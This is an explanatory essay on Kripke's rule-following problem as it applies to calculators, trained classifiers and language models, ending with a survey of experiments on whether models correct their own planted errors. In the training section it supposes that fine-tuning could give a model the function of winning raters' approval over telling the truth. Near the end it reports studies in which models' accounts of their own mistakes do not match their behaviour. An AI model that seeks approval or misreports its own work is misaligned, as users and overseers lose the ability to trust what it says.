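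A short proof shows that no machine with a fixed number of states can multiply binary numbers of every size if it reads them from the right, one pair of digits at a time, and prints one digit of the product for each pair. Suppose the machine has ten states and both numbers are 2^11, which in binary is a 1 followed by eleven 0s. The machine reads eleven pairs of 0s, then a pair of 1s, then only 0s. The product is 2^22, so it should print twenty-two 0s and then a 1. From the thirteenth step to the twenty-third, it reads only 0s. Those are eleven steps and the machine has only ten states, so it must repeat a state, and because the input stays the same, it then repeats the same cycle of states forever. If its first twenty-two digits are correct, every step in the cycle prints a 0, so it never prints the 1. A machine with more states fails in the same way on larger numbers.

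A functionalist could compare the brain to a Turing machine instead, since a Turing machine has an unlimited tape. Kripke replied that a Turing machine is not a piece of hardware, and that "Turing program" would be a better name. Any physical device that runs the program has limited storage, makes occasional slips and eventually breaks down, so for some pairs of numbers it will never give the product. Burgess illustrates the consequence with an invented function, nultiplication. To nultiply two numbers is to multiply them if they are below *N* and to answer 0 otherwise, where *N* is a power of 10 with more digits than the visible universe has elementary particles. No person or machine will ever be able to write out numbers that large, so every correct product that anyone ever obtains will fit nultiplication as well as multiplication.

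A device can malfunction only relative to a program, because to malfunction is to fail to do what it is supposed to do, and physics does not describe what things are supposed to do. If a device answers 0 for two enormous numbers, that is a malfunction if it is a multiplier but the correct output if it is a nultiplier. We therefore cannot use its malfunctions to find out which program it is running, so it does not help to say that a device multiplies if it would give the product whenever nothing went wrong. Burgess regards this argument of Kripke's as the most crucial point in the lecture. Buechner (2011), in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules*, describes the problem as a circle, because we need to set aside a machine's breakdowns to know which function it computes, but we need to know which function it computes to recognise its breakdowns. Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*,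 adds that relative to an eccentric enough program, a gear that sticks is working properly and a gear that turns freely is faulty.

Turing's errors of functioning are departures from what a machine's designers intended. Kripke imagined a machine that had fallen from the sky, with no designers to consult. Its finder could not identify such errors by comparing what the machine did with what its designers intended.

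Many ordinary computers store whole numbers in 32 binary digits, so the largest number they can hold this way is 4,294,967,295, and adding 1 to it gives 0. A bank's programmer would treat that 0 as a serious error, but the same circuit can also serve cryptographers, who often want numbers to wrap around like the hours on a clock and would consider 0 the right answer.

Readers who commented on Feser's article, including a former programmer, objected that an engineer could tell an adding machine from a quadding machine by inspecting its logic circuits, even if the machine were found on another planet. They are partly right. A quadding machine has to check whether either number is 57 or more, so an engineer who finds no such check can predict that the machine will show 125 for 68 + 57. Inspection can settle what the machine will do with any input it can take, but not whether 125 would be correct,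 because a quadding machine whose builder forgot to install the check would also show 125. Inspection helps even less with multiplication and nultiplication, because they differ only for numbers too long for any machine to hold.

Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, replied that a minor elaboration of the standard account of physical computation avoids the circle. This elaboration has to specify the conditions for normal operation without mentioning the function that the machine computes. That seems feasible up to a point for a calculator, since one could list a temperature range, a supply voltage and an arrangement of parts. But the list also fixes the size of the calculator's memory. To cover all numbers, the account must describe what the calculator would do with more memory, and there are many ways of adding memory, including some that would make it a nultiplier.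 Buechner (2018), in *Does Kripke’s Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View*, thinks we may never know just what computers are unless someone solves this problem. That seems too pessimistic about everyday computing, where owners and engineers agree on what counts as a fault, although their agreement is not a fact about the machine.

Burgess doubts that the argument works against every kind of functionalism. David Lewis's version defines pain by its typical causes and effects, such as injury and the desire for relief. It doesn't involve an abstract program that a body might run imperfectly, and Burgess cannot see how Kripke's point about imperfect machines would apply to it.

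### One gate, two functions

A separate problem arises even for a tiny device that never breaks down. An electronic gate with two inputs might output a high voltage only when both inputs are high. We can't say which logical function it computes until we decide which voltage stands for 1 ("true") and which for 0 ("false").

| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
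| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |

If high means 1, the gate computes AND, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. If high means 0, it computes OR, which gives 1 when at least one input is 1. Philosophers call this computational indeterminacy.

The same thing happens with arithmetic. Suppose a circuit adds four-digit binary numbers but has no room for a fifth digit, so it drops 16 from any total of 16 or more. Given the voltages for 13 and 12 (1101 and 1100), it produces those for 9 (1001). If we swap the meanings of high and low voltage, the same inputs stand for 2 and 3 (0010 and 0011), and the output stands for 6 (0110). On this reading, the circuit always adds the two numbers and then adds 1.

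Shagrir (2022) argues in *The Nature of Physical Computation* that what a system computes depends partly on what its states represent, because a physical system can implement several formal structures at once. Gualtiero Piccinini, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Joe Dewhurst have challenged this argument. One objection Shagrir discusses is that the computation can be identified in a more basic way that doesn't depend on what the states represent. For the gate, this could be the pattern of high and low voltages. That would give a single answer to what the gate computes, but the answer would be neither AND nor OR, and the owner of the four-digit circuit couldn't use this approach to determine whether 6 was the right result for 2 and 3. Another objection appeals to the system's surroundings without treating its states as representations. This might settle which rule the machine follows, but the answer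 would then depend on something outside the machine.

Computational indeterminacy does not by itself make malfunction depend on how we interpret the voltages. If the gate's output stuck at low when both inputs were high, the gate would be wrong both as an AND gate and as an OR gate. Settling what the voltages mean does not answer Kripke's problem either. Once we agree that high means 1, the gate's four cases determine which function it computes, but a circuit for long multiplication could still be a multiplier or a nultiplier.

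### Dispositions

The most widely discussed reply to Kripke appeals to dispositions, meaning what a person or machine would do in given circumstances. Nobody had asked Ann for 68 + 57 before, but she was already disposed to answer 125, which seems to rule out that she was following a function that gives 5.

Kripke answered that Ann's dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are so long that she would die before finishing reading them, so the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from addition only for those. Blackburn replied that even a wine glass has dispositions it will never display. It would break if someone struck it on Alpha Centauri, though no glass would survive the journey. Similarly, Ann's answer for enormous numbers is the one she would reach by repeating the steps she already takes. Paul Boghossian objected that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri without changing, whereas Ann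 might need a brain the size of the universe to do the sum. With that brain she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that doesn't mean she has the potential to become world champion.

Blackburn's idea looks better for addition than Boghossian's comparison suggests. At each step, a binary adding machine is in one of only eight situations, since there are four possible pairs of digits and it is either carrying 1 or not. All eight can occur within a few seconds, and a longer sum only repeats them. The sceptic must then claim that the right response to one of these situations changes after, say, a trillion digits, although nothing in the machine counts digits. A defender of dispositions will say that the machine would carry on as before, but the sceptic will ask why that is correct for a machine that will have worn out by then.

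Mistakes are a greater problem for the view that a person's dispositions determine what he means. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Smith regularly forgets to carry and answers 28 to 19 + 19. On this view, he means a function that gives 28, so his answer is right. We cannot solve the problem by saying that he would answer 38 if he made no mistakes, because what counts as a mistake depends on what he means.

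In 2020 the philosopher Jared Warren tried to pick out the relevant dispositions without mentioning meaning or mistakes. According to Reiland's *Rule-Following II* (2024), Warren calls a situation normal if nothing inside or outside a person, such as drunkenness or exhaustion, is interfering with her thinking. A response is stable only if she repeats it when she checks and rechecks. On his account, Ann means addition if she would stably answer with the sum in the overwhelming majority of normal situations. Warren builds complex dispositions out of simple ones to cover very large numbers.

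Miller and Sultanescu object that Ann could meet Warren's condition while meaning a quus-like function and answering wrongly. They assume what Warren denies, since he holds that meaning addition consists in meeting the condition. Reiland also reports a more troubling objection from Guardo. Ann has careless and drunken dispositions as well as careful ones, and Warren needs to explain why only the careful ones determine what she means without saying that the others include mistakes.

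Warren's proposal gives an odd result for a pocket calculator whose multiplication table contains 54 for 7 × 8. With a fresh battery and at room temperature, the calculator gives that answer every time. It also gets most products of long numbers wrong, because nearly all of them involve multiplying a 7 by an 8 at some step. By Warren's test, it is not multiplying but computing some other function without error. The test does better with Wittgenstein's pupil, who writes 1004 after 1000 with a clear head and sticks to it. He seems to be following his own rule correctly, and he is wrong only by his teacher's. Warren can therefore count slips as mistakes, but he cannot count a learner as wrong by the learner's own rule when the learner gives an answer consistently and with a clear head.

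Kripke also objected that dispositions are the wrong kind of fact. If Ann means addition, it follows that she should answer 125, not that she will. Reiland finds this objection convincing for words but not for mental representation in general. Speaking is intentional, so a word's meaning has to guide the speaker and make her use of it reasonable. But not every mental representation can be an intentional act, because intentional acts already depend on representations. So a dispositional theory of what a mind's inner states represent doesn't have to explain guidance, though it still has to explain error. The same may be true of a machine's inner states.

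### Simplicity and naturalness

Addition is simpler than quaddition, but that does not answer the sceptic. Scientists prefer simple hypotheses when deciding which of several is true, whereas the sceptic denies that there is any fact about which function Ann means. Kripke also pointed out that nobody had worked out the relevant measure of simplicity. And Ann does not seem to find out what she means by looking for the simplest explanation of her past behaviour.

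In 1983 Lewis argued that simplicity helps make it true that someone means addition. He held that some properties are more natural than others because the things that have them really are alike. All cases of adding are alike in a way that cases of quadding are not, because quadding is one thing for small numbers and another for large ones, which Lewis judged "worse by a disjunction". On this view, Ann means whatever the best overall interpretation assigns to her, and that interpretation has to fit her behaviour and assign natural meanings over unnatural ones where possible. Burgess compares her use of "plus" to a diamond cutter's tap, which touches only a small part of the crystal but splits it along a plane that was already there.

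Burgess himself finds this picture incredible but has no argument against it, and he wonders whether Kripke had a better answer. Lewis's examples of perfectly natural properties are electric charge and being spherical, and Boghossian objects that he sees no obvious notion of naturalness that would cover both physical properties and mathematical functions. Carla Merino-Rajme has argued that facts about naturalness cannot guide Ann because she has no access to them. Reiland accepts this for the meanings of words but again thinks that it doesn't affect a theory of mental representation.

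Lewis's account handles the faulty calculator better than Warren's does. Multiplication is much more natural than a function that follows a table with one odd entry, so 54 can count as a mistake even though the calculator always gives it. But the calculator gets most long products wrong, so Lewis's account needs a standard for how poorly a more natural function can fit the outputs and still be the one the machine follows. The account's verdict on the 32-bit computer is doubtful, because clock arithmetic is fairly natural and fits every output. The bank's computer would then be doing clock arithmetic correctly, whatever the bank wanted. Naturalness doesn't help with the gate, because AND is no more natural than OR.

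### Meaning as a primitive fact

Kripke considered the reply that meaning addition is a state of its own kind, which nobody can explain in terms of dispositions, feelings or anything else. He found this reply desperate because it leaves the state completely mysterious. He also saw a logical difficulty, since it is hard to conceive of a finite state of mind that nobody could interpret in a quus-like way.

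Colin McGinn replied that the sceptic assumes without argument that facts about meaning must reduce to facts of some other kind. Boghossian added that Kripke would have to show that irreducible meanings are inherently strange, and that he doesn't. Lawson (2025), in *Kripkenstein's Monster*, disputes the difficulty about finite minds, arguing that Ann doesn't need to store infinitely many answers, only to have a capacity that she can apply to any new case. The binary adding machine supports this argument, since it can handle numbers of any length with two internal states. But Lawson also cites a footnote in which Kripke remarks that even someone who could survey an infinite addition table might read it in a non-standard way. The sceptic's case therefore doesn't rest only on the limits of Ann's mind.

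McDowell and Barry Stroud reject the footnote's assumption that whatever is in Ann's mind requires a particular answer only once someone has interpreted it. If understanding "plus" is not like having a sign before one's mind, there is nothing to interpret. They still need to explain how her understanding guides her. Boghossian and Crispin Wright have each argued that following a rule involves reasoning from the rule to the case at hand. Boghossian thinks this leads to a regress, because such reasoning is itself a case of following rules. Miller answers that people trained in a custom apply the rule directly, with no further inference. This is close to what Wittgenstein says in section 201, but it relies on custom again, which the search for something inside Ann was meant to avoid.

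*Computational Implementation* (2016) takes a similar view of machines, treating a physical system's realising a computation as a primitive concept on the ground that most philosophically interesting concepts resist definition in other terms. It is reasonable to use a concept without defining it, but that doesn't tell us whether the machine from the sky multiplies or nultiplies. Insisting that there must be an answer also creates a problem. Boghossian argues that if people mean something determinate, facts of other kinds cannot fix what it is. Two people could then be alike in every other respect and yet mean different things by "plus". If the same were true of machines, two identical calculators with identical histories could compute different functions without anyone ever being able to discover the difference, and most engineers would sooner conclude that there was none.

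### Machines and people

Kripke's argument was originally about people, and its main steps apply to them as much as to machines. Burgess notes that people seem to have one advantage, since we can ask them what they are doing. He would reply that he was multiplying, but the sceptic would then ask what he means by "multiplying". A chatbot would give the same reply and face the same question.

Feser holds that nothing physical could make a machine add rather than quadd. He thinks people are different, and he regards human thought that grasps abstract concepts as immaterial. But Kripke's sceptic did not limit Ann to physical facts. If Ann means addition by being in an immaterial state, the sceptic can still ask what makes it a state of meaning addition rather than quaddition. Feser could say that such a state needs no interpretation, but this is the primitivist reply again, and a primitivist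 would need a separate argument to show that only people have such states.

The case against functionalism requires a difference between people and programs. Its premises are that people determinately mean addition and that no physical fact determines which program a brain is running. It follows that meaning addition cannot consist in running a program. A sceptic who thinks that nobody determinately means anything will reject the first premise, so he cannot use this argument to show that people follow rules and machines do not.

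If the sceptic is right about people, a calculator has no advantage over Ann's brain in having been designed to add. Its designers are people, so they would have no determinate idea of addition to build into it.

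## Can design, training or a community settle when a learner is wrong?

Suppose an engineer trains a network to tell wolves from huskies. Every wolf in her training photographs stands on snow and every husky on grass, and the network learns to sort them all correctly. She then shows it a husky on snow, and it outputs "wolf". The circuits work and the arithmetic is right, so this is not what Turing called an error of functioning. If nothing inside the machine makes the output a mistake, the standard for judging it may come from what the engineer wanted, from how training shaped the network, or from the people who use the word "wolf".

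The case is close to a real one. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) describes a simple classifier that researchers trained on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further images it answered "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal's colour, position or pose. To test whether people would notice, the researchers showed ten of its answers, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the students saw which parts of the images had produced the answers, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

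### What the designer wanted

For a pocket calculator, the designer's intention usually settles the matter. If a calculator shows 54 for 7 × 8, its designer can compare the machine with two things she wrote down, the circuit plan and the multiplication table. If the circuit departs from the plan, the factory made the mistake. If the plan itself contains 54, she made it. Either way the answer is wrong, because she built the machine to multiply. (This sets aside Kripke's doubt about what she herself meant.)

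*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* extends this idea to language models. It argues that a thermostat that reads "70.3 F" in a room at that temperature displays a truth because its makers designed it to show the temperature, even though it has no intentions of its own. ChatGPT's makers similarly designed it to answer questions with true sentences, so its sentences can be true or false. An exact duplicate that arose by accident, like Wittgenstein's accidental calculating machine, would not state anything.

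The engineer who trained a network to recognise wolves has less to judge her machine against than the calculator's designer. She wrote down the network's formula and training procedure, which the machine carried out perfectly, but not the rule it learnt. She probably could not have written down the rule she wanted, since people who recognise wolves easily can rarely list the features they use. This is a common reason for training a network instead of programming one. She therefore has no plan to compare the learnt rule with, and can only accept or reject the network's answers to particular photographs.

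Her intention settles the case of the husky on snow. She wanted "wolf" to apply only to wolves, so calling a husky a wolf is wrong by her standard. But she may never have considered a cross between a wolf and a dog, or a stuffed wolf in a museum, and her intention may not settle those cases. If she says that "wolf" should apply to whatever zoologists call a wolf, she is leaving the decision to other people.

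The mistake also seems to be largely hers. She believed that the network would learn the difference between two animals from her photographs, but it learned the difference between their backgrounds. For a ski resort that bought the network to detect snow, "wolf" would be the right answer for every snowy picture, and the resort could rename the output without changing any weights. If the buyer's purpose can make the same response right or wrong, the standard comes from the people who use the network, much as it did with the bent engine rod.

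The researchers in the real experiment wanted a bad classifier, so when it called a husky a wolf, it did what they had planned. They still counted the answer as a mistake because they had also decided that the output "wolf" would mean that the picture showed a wolf. Designers normally intend an output to have a certain meaning and also intend it to be true, but this experiment separates the two intentions. An output is false because of the meaning its designers give it, even if they hope it will be false.

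### A function from training

Some philosophers think a system's history can give it a standard even if nobody intended one. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, describes the usual example, in which a frog shoots its tongue at a speck of dirt. The frog's eyes, brain and tongue have the function of catching flies because catching flies kept its ancestors alive. They still have that function when the frog catches dirt, so the brain state that triggered the tongue misrepresented the dirt as a fly. Ruth Millikan, Fred Dretske and others developed this approach, which is called teleosemantics.

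Having a function in this sense differs from having a disposition. The frog is disposed to snap at dirt as well as flies, but only some of the things it does explain, through its history, why it has the mechanism. In a 1990 paper on Kripke's problem, Millikan used the example of the male hoverfly, which turns to intercept a passing female by an angle that depends on how fast her image crosses his eye. Another rule might match this one at every speed hoverflies have ever met but differ at some other speed. Millikan answered that the part of the rival rule that differs plays no role in explaining how earlier males found mates, so following that rule is not the mechanism's function.

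Training can play the role of evolution. The engineer's procedure kept the changes to the weights that brought the answers closer to the labels. An internal state that produces the answer "wolf" therefore exists because it occurred with the label "wolf", and one could say that its function is to indicate wolves. When a husky on snow triggers the state, it fails at that function. On this account the mistake is the network's own, and it would still be a mistake if the engineer died or lost interest.

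But the same history also fits other functions. Reiland recounts that Kripke invented the word "tabair" for anything that is either a table away from the Eiffel Tower or a chair at its base. "Wolf or husky on snow" has the same form, and both it and plain "snow" fit every photograph in the engineer's collection.

A small calculation shows how training could produce the snow rule. Suppose a network has two inputs, one for snow and one for the shape of a wolf. Snow fills more of the picture, so its input is 3 when present and 0 otherwise, while the shape input is 1 or 0. The network multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, and it is trained to output 1 for wolves and 0 for huskies. Both weights start at 0, and training changes each in proportion to its input, so the snow weight grows three times as fast as the shape weight. The weights stop changing at 0.3 for snow and 0.1 for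 shape.

| Photograph | Snow's contribution | Shape's contribution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf on snow (in training) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Husky on grass (in training) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Husky on snow (new) | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Wolf on grass (new) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The network fits its training examples exactly and gets both new cases wrong by the engineer's standard.

Millikan's reply to the odd hoverfly rule does not help here, because snow does help explain the network's success. It is the main reason the network's total was high for the wolf photographs. The wolves explain a different part of the success, since they are why the engineer labelled those photographs "wolf". If the function depends on what the network responded to, its state indicates mostly snow and is right about the new photograph, but if the function depends on why the response earned a good score, its state indicates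 wolves and is wrong. Both explanations are true, and the network's training history does not determine which one fixes the function.

Dretske discussed a natural version of this problem in 1986. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes downwards, so the bacteria swim down, away from surface water whose oxygen would kill them. A bar magnet can draw them up into that water, where they die. The magnets have failed if their function is to indicate water without oxygen, but have worked properly if it is to indicate the direction of the field. Dretske thought that an animal that keeps learning new signs of the same thing could escape this ambiguity, because its internal state could not have the function of indicating any fixed list of signs.

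This suggests how to improve the engineer's case. One photograph of a husky on snow, labelled "husky", would rule out both "snow" and "wolf or husky on snow". More varied photographs, and further training as new ones came in, would leave wolves as the most obvious thing the rewarded cases shared. But they would not rule out every alternative, and once she freezes the weights, the network's list of cues is closed, like the bacteria's.

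### Several trainings, several functions

Language models complicate the appeal to history because developers train them in stages with different aims. The longest stage, pre-training, teaches the model to predict missing words in existing text. Developers then fine-tune it on narrower tasks, often by having people rate its answers and adjusting its weights to favour the answers they prefer. Suppose a user describes a husky on snow and asks what it is, and people who wrote such descriptions online usually took the animal for a wolf. The answer "wolf" would then be a success by the aim of pre-training because it predicts what people usually wrote. During fine-tuning, raters would mark that answer down if they knew dogs but might reward it otherwise.

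Philosophers disagree about which stage of training or use can settle when a model is wrong. Grindrod reports that Patrick Butlin doubted in 2021 whether predicting words could give a model any function that concerns the world. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière replied in 2023 that fine-tuning can give it one, for instance when raters reward answers for being true. They also suggested that a few worked examples in a user's request may set a standard of correctness, and that a model may learn the rules of a game from records of play.

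Grindrod agrees with Butlin about pre-training, since a model could learn to predict an artificial language whose words referred to nothing, and it would work the same way. But he finds it odd that fine-tuning should make the difference between meaning something and meaning nothing, when it contributes so little to what makes these models impressive. This may not be a strong objection, because a short final stage can give a tool its purpose, as when a handle turns a blade that took a week to forge into a chisel. A more serious worry is that raters reward what they approve of, so fine-tuning might give a model the function of winning approval, which fits its training history at least as well as the function of telling the truth.

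Grindrod's own proposal relies on the history of the words rather than the history of the model. On Millikan's theory of language, a word survives because it is useful to both speakers and hearers, and this gives it a function that it keeps even when it fails. "Wolf" has such a history among English speakers. An ant whose trail in the sand happens to spell "wolf" has not used the word, because the word's history did not affect the trail's shape. How speakers have used "wolf" partly determines where a language model writes it, so on this view the model's output belongs to the same history and means what theirs means.

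If that is right, a chatbot that answers "That is a wolf" has produced a false English sentence, whatever its internal states indicate. This explains where an output's meaning comes from, which Turing left open. The account fits the image network less well, because its single output unit did not come to stand for wolves through exposure to English. The engineer labeled it with the word.

### The practice of checking

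Kripke's own response to his sceptic, offered on Wittgenstein's behalf, also appeals to something beyond the individual. He called it a sceptical solution because it grants that no fact about Ann makes it true that she means addition. Instead, it describes when other people may say that she does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her answers must agree with the community's often enough, especially in easy cases, and her wrong answers must not be bizarre. Others would recognise a forgotten carry as a slip, but they would find 5 a bizarre answer to 68 + 57. Such judgements are useful because, for example, a shopper who wants five apples needs a grocer who counts as he does.

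On this view, people can call an answer a mistake about wolves only if whoever gave it mostly gets wolves right. A network that had learnt from varied photographs and misclassified one unusual husky would meet that condition. The engineer's network meets it only until someone shows it wolves without snow. The more systematic its failures are, the less they look like its own mistakes. After a few dozen new photographs, people would stop describing it as bad at recognising wolves and start describing it as a mislabelled snow detector.

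Critics have asked whether the sceptical solution faces the same doubt that prompted it. It replaces facts about meaning with a rule for when to say that someone means addition, and that rule also has to cover new cases. The sceptic can propose a version that diverges in those cases and ask what about Ann's community excludes it. Boghossian, Anandi Hattiangadi and Miller have argued in different ways that someone who denies all facts about meaning therefore cannot explain what talk of meaning is for. George Wilson replies that Kripke's argument refutes only one account of such facts, in which speakers must single out the standard for a word before they use it. He proposes instead that what people mean gets settled over time, but Miller thinks the sceptic's argument defeats this account too.

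Whole communities can also be wrong. Everyone in a village might mistake huskies on distant snow for wolves. If "wolf" correctly applied to whatever the villagers are inclined to call a wolf, they could not be mistaken, which is the same problem that Ann's dispositions faced. A defender of the community standard can answer that the villagers' practice includes checking their first reactions. They can walk closer, ask a breeder or look for a collar, and they stop calling the animal a wolf when these checks count against it. "Wolf" would then correctly apply to whatever the villagers would still call a wolf after checking.

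This answer works when a check is available. Suppose that only a genetic test could reveal that a certain pack were dogs, and that the test was centuries away. The villagers seem already wrong to call the pack wolves, although nothing in their practice could have shown it. A defender could say that the test gave "wolf" a slightly new meaning, but few people who learn of such a test would describe it that way. A community's practice explains well how a standard is maintained and taught, but less well how the standard can apply to cases the community cannot check.

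Seo and Thorson (2022), in *Computation, Rule Following, and Ethics in AIs*, apply the community view to machines and find a further limit. Someone working out a restaurant tip can get the percentage wrong, and what counts as wrong is not up to them alone, because other people can check the sum. With ethical rules, however, there may be no widely agreed community to do the checking. Seo and Thorson recall the playwright Jean Kerr, who gave her sons a list of rules before a dinner party. The boys kept to the letter of the list but ate the daisies on the table, which she had not thought to forbid. Other parents would side with Kerr, but on questions such as capital punishment, an appeal to the community produces several answers.

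For trained systems, the nearest thing to a community's verdict is usually a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with an answer key. Barman and colleagues point out that a speaker is corrected by a continuing practice, while a model under test is scored only against a frozen record of judgements about fixed cases. If a tired worker labelled a photograph of a husky "wolf", a network that answers "wolf" scores a point and one that answers "husky" does not. People may notice the error and publish a corrected version, but that correction comes from the continuing practice. Barman and colleagues add that the practice fixes which answers are correct without showing what ability produces them, and a frozen record has the same limitation. The engineer could have tested her network on a thousand more photographs of wolves on snow and huskies on grass without finding out anything about what it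 had learnt.

### Treating an answer as open to correction

All these standards could apply to something that doesn't care about meeting them. The wolf network will call the same husky a wolf however many times it is tested. Several philosophers hold that a being makes mistakes, in the full sense, only if it can treat its own answers as possibly wrong.

John Haugeland argued that thinking about an object requires a commitment to standards that one's own judgements may fail to meet. A chess player who sees two white kings on the board concludes that something is wrong and looks for the cause, which may be the board or her eyesight. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Brian Cantwell Smith called the calculation that machines do very well "reckoning" and reserved "judgement" for systems that care whether their representations are faithful to the world. Robert Brandom similarly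 held that to assert something is to take responsibility for it, which includes giving reasons when challenged and withdrawing the claim if the reasons fail.

The demand would be too strong if it applied to each single occasion. Wittgenstein's pupil sees nothing to correct in his 1004, yet most people would agree with his teacher that he has made a mistake. But correction is part of his lesson, and he has accepted it before. The demand is more plausible if it concerns a general ability, which may fail in a particular case.

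The frog and the network both lack this ability. One can say that the frog's brain misrepresents the dirt, but the frog cannot treat "fly" as a claim that it got wrong. It may be best to distinguish two grades of fallibility. In the lower grade, an answer can be false by a standard that applies to the answerer through its history or its place in a practice, and in the higher grade, the answerer can also hold itself to that standard. The wolf network has at most the lower grade. It did change in response to its errors during training, but only because the engineer supplied the right label each time, and nothing in the network could have questioned a label.

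### Do language models correct themselves?

Language models can at least produce the words of self-correction, and researchers have tested whether they do so without being asked to. In most of these tests, the researchers plant an error, because a model's own errors are hard to collect and may only show that it doesn't know the right answer.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated ignorance from a failure to use what a model knows. He gave each model the same error in two ways, once as something the user had written and once as the beginning of the model's own answer. A model that corrects the user's error has the knowledge it needs to correct its own. Tsui measured the gap as a "blind spot":

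blind spot = 1 − (success rate when the error is the model's own) / (success rate when it is the user's)

For example, a model that answered correctly in 55.6% of cases when the error was the user's, and in 36.3% when the error was presented as its own, has a blind spot of about 35%. The average blind spot across 14 open models that answer without long written reasoning was 64.5%. The errors ranged from simple ones, such as answering 3 for 1 + 1, to faulty steps in long mathematical solutions.

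Tsui reduced the average blind spot by 89.3% by adding the single word "Wait" after the error. Training one model on 5,306 examples of reasoning that contained corrections cut its blind spot by 76%. He traces the problem to training data. In most of the ordinary training sets he examined, half or more of the answers contained no words such as "wait" or "however", because people prefer to write and reward polished answers. "Reasoning models", which learn to write out long working before they answer, had small blind spots, and some corrected their own errors slightly more often than the user's.

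*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) also found that every model tested corrected some planted errors without being prompted, including models whose makers had not advertised any training for self-correction. But all of the models except DeepSeek's R1 did noticeably worse with the errors than without them.

A right answer after a planted error does not necessarily mean that the model noticed the error. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, put false sums such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the working of four reasoning models. In 55% to 78% of runs on school arithmetic problems, three models of the R1 family carried the error through to a wrong conclusion in their working and then gave the right final answer anyway. They explicitly corrected the error in fewer than 6% of runs. A fourth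 model, Qwen3-4B, openly corrected it in 42.7% of runs on the same problems and 81.9% on harder ones. The researchers infer that the models have a hidden ability to detect errors. To test whether the models were simply solving the problem afresh, they hid the original question, and the pattern persisted.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, interpret similar behaviour more cautiously. They took solutions that a small model, Gemma-2-9B, had got right, corrupted one step, and made the model continue from there, 21,238 times in all. The model followed the false step to a wrong answer in 3.9% of continuations on school arithmetic, 22.3% on general knowledge questions and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. On the arithmetic it rarely mentioned the error, and Jia and Mu conclude that it mostly ignored its written working. If so, its right answers there don't show that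 it corrected the error.

Their study also shows how hard it is to count corrections. Another language model sorted the continuations into those that corrected the false step and those that silently passed over it. Among the continuations that avoided a wrong answer, the share it classed as silent ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on the wording of its instructions. Two human judges read 500 cases and agreed completely about which ones had followed the error. They also found that, under the main instructions, the sorting model had counted too many cases as self-correction.

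Models are much worse at correcting errors that arise naturally than planted ones. In Phan and colleagues' runs without planted errors, the 8-billion-weight R1 model reached a wrong conclusion in its working on 17.5% of the school problems. It recovered in the final answer on 1.9% of the problems, or about one in nine of those it had got wrong. When Tsui took errors that models had made and failed to correct, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The rest may be errors that the models did not know enough to catch. A model that can add is unlikely to produce a planted slip such as 3 + 4 = 6, but its own errors come from the same weights it would have to use to find them. The wolf network is an extreme example, since the only cue it could use to check its answer is the snow that caused the error.

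*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) measured separately how well models detect, locate and repair their errors. GPT-3.5 detected 82% of its errors and a version of Claude only 10%, yet both repaired their errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger DeepSeek model. The paper's explanation is that stronger models make fewer shallow errors, so their remaining errors are harder to fix. Claude's figures also suggest that a model can repair an answer without having identified it as wrong, perhaps by trying again. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that models locate their errors better when they write their reasoning in separate steps. The gains were largest, at 20% to 40%, when an outside checker with access to the correct answer told the model whether its own was wrong, but some gain remained without the checker.

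The experiments show that many models can change a wrong answer without a person pointing out the error, which the wolf network cannot do. This falls short of showing the commitment that Haugeland and Brandom had in mind. Someone who takes responsibility for what she says should be at least as ready to correct her own claims as a stranger's, and most of Tsui's models were much less ready, though people often overlook their own slips too. Adding the word "Wait" largely closes the gap, perhaps because the models had the standard all along and needed a reminder, or perhaps because "Wait" is followed by a correction in the text they learnt from and they continue in the same way. Learning the response from examples does not by itself disqualify it, since children also learn from others when to say "I was wrong".

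A model's own account of its error is not good evidence either. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study of six leading models, compared their explanations of a mistake with their accuracy and confidence in separate sessions, and found that these did not always match. A fluent admission of error may therefore be a poor guide to how the model will answer next time.

Tsui, Jia and Mu, and Phan and colleagues all planted real errors, so a model could do well in their experiments by readily changing its answer, even if it was bad at telling when it should. A better test would also include false accusations of error. A person who responds to evidence will stop calling a husky a wolf when someone points out its blue eyes and collar, but will keep calling it a husky when someone merely insists that it is a wolf.

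## Does open-ended learning need something no algorithm has?

A person who stops calling an animal a wolf when she notices its collar has treated the collar as evidence. Nobody gave her a complete list of what counts for or against an animal being a wolf, and nobody could write one, because a microchip, a tin of dog food or a neighbour's remark might matter in some case. Several philosophers and biologists have argued that people and other living things can handle cases that no list covers, and that algorithms cannot.

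### Rules and situations

In *What Computers Can't Do*, the philosopher Dreyfus (1972) gave the example "The idea is in the pen." A program might have rules about the sizes of things that fit into playpens, pigpens and fountain pens. An idea has no size, so the program would have to reject the sentence or guess its meaning. People talking about promising authors understand it immediately, even though it strikes them as odd. Dreyfus thought they do this without applying a rule or guessing.

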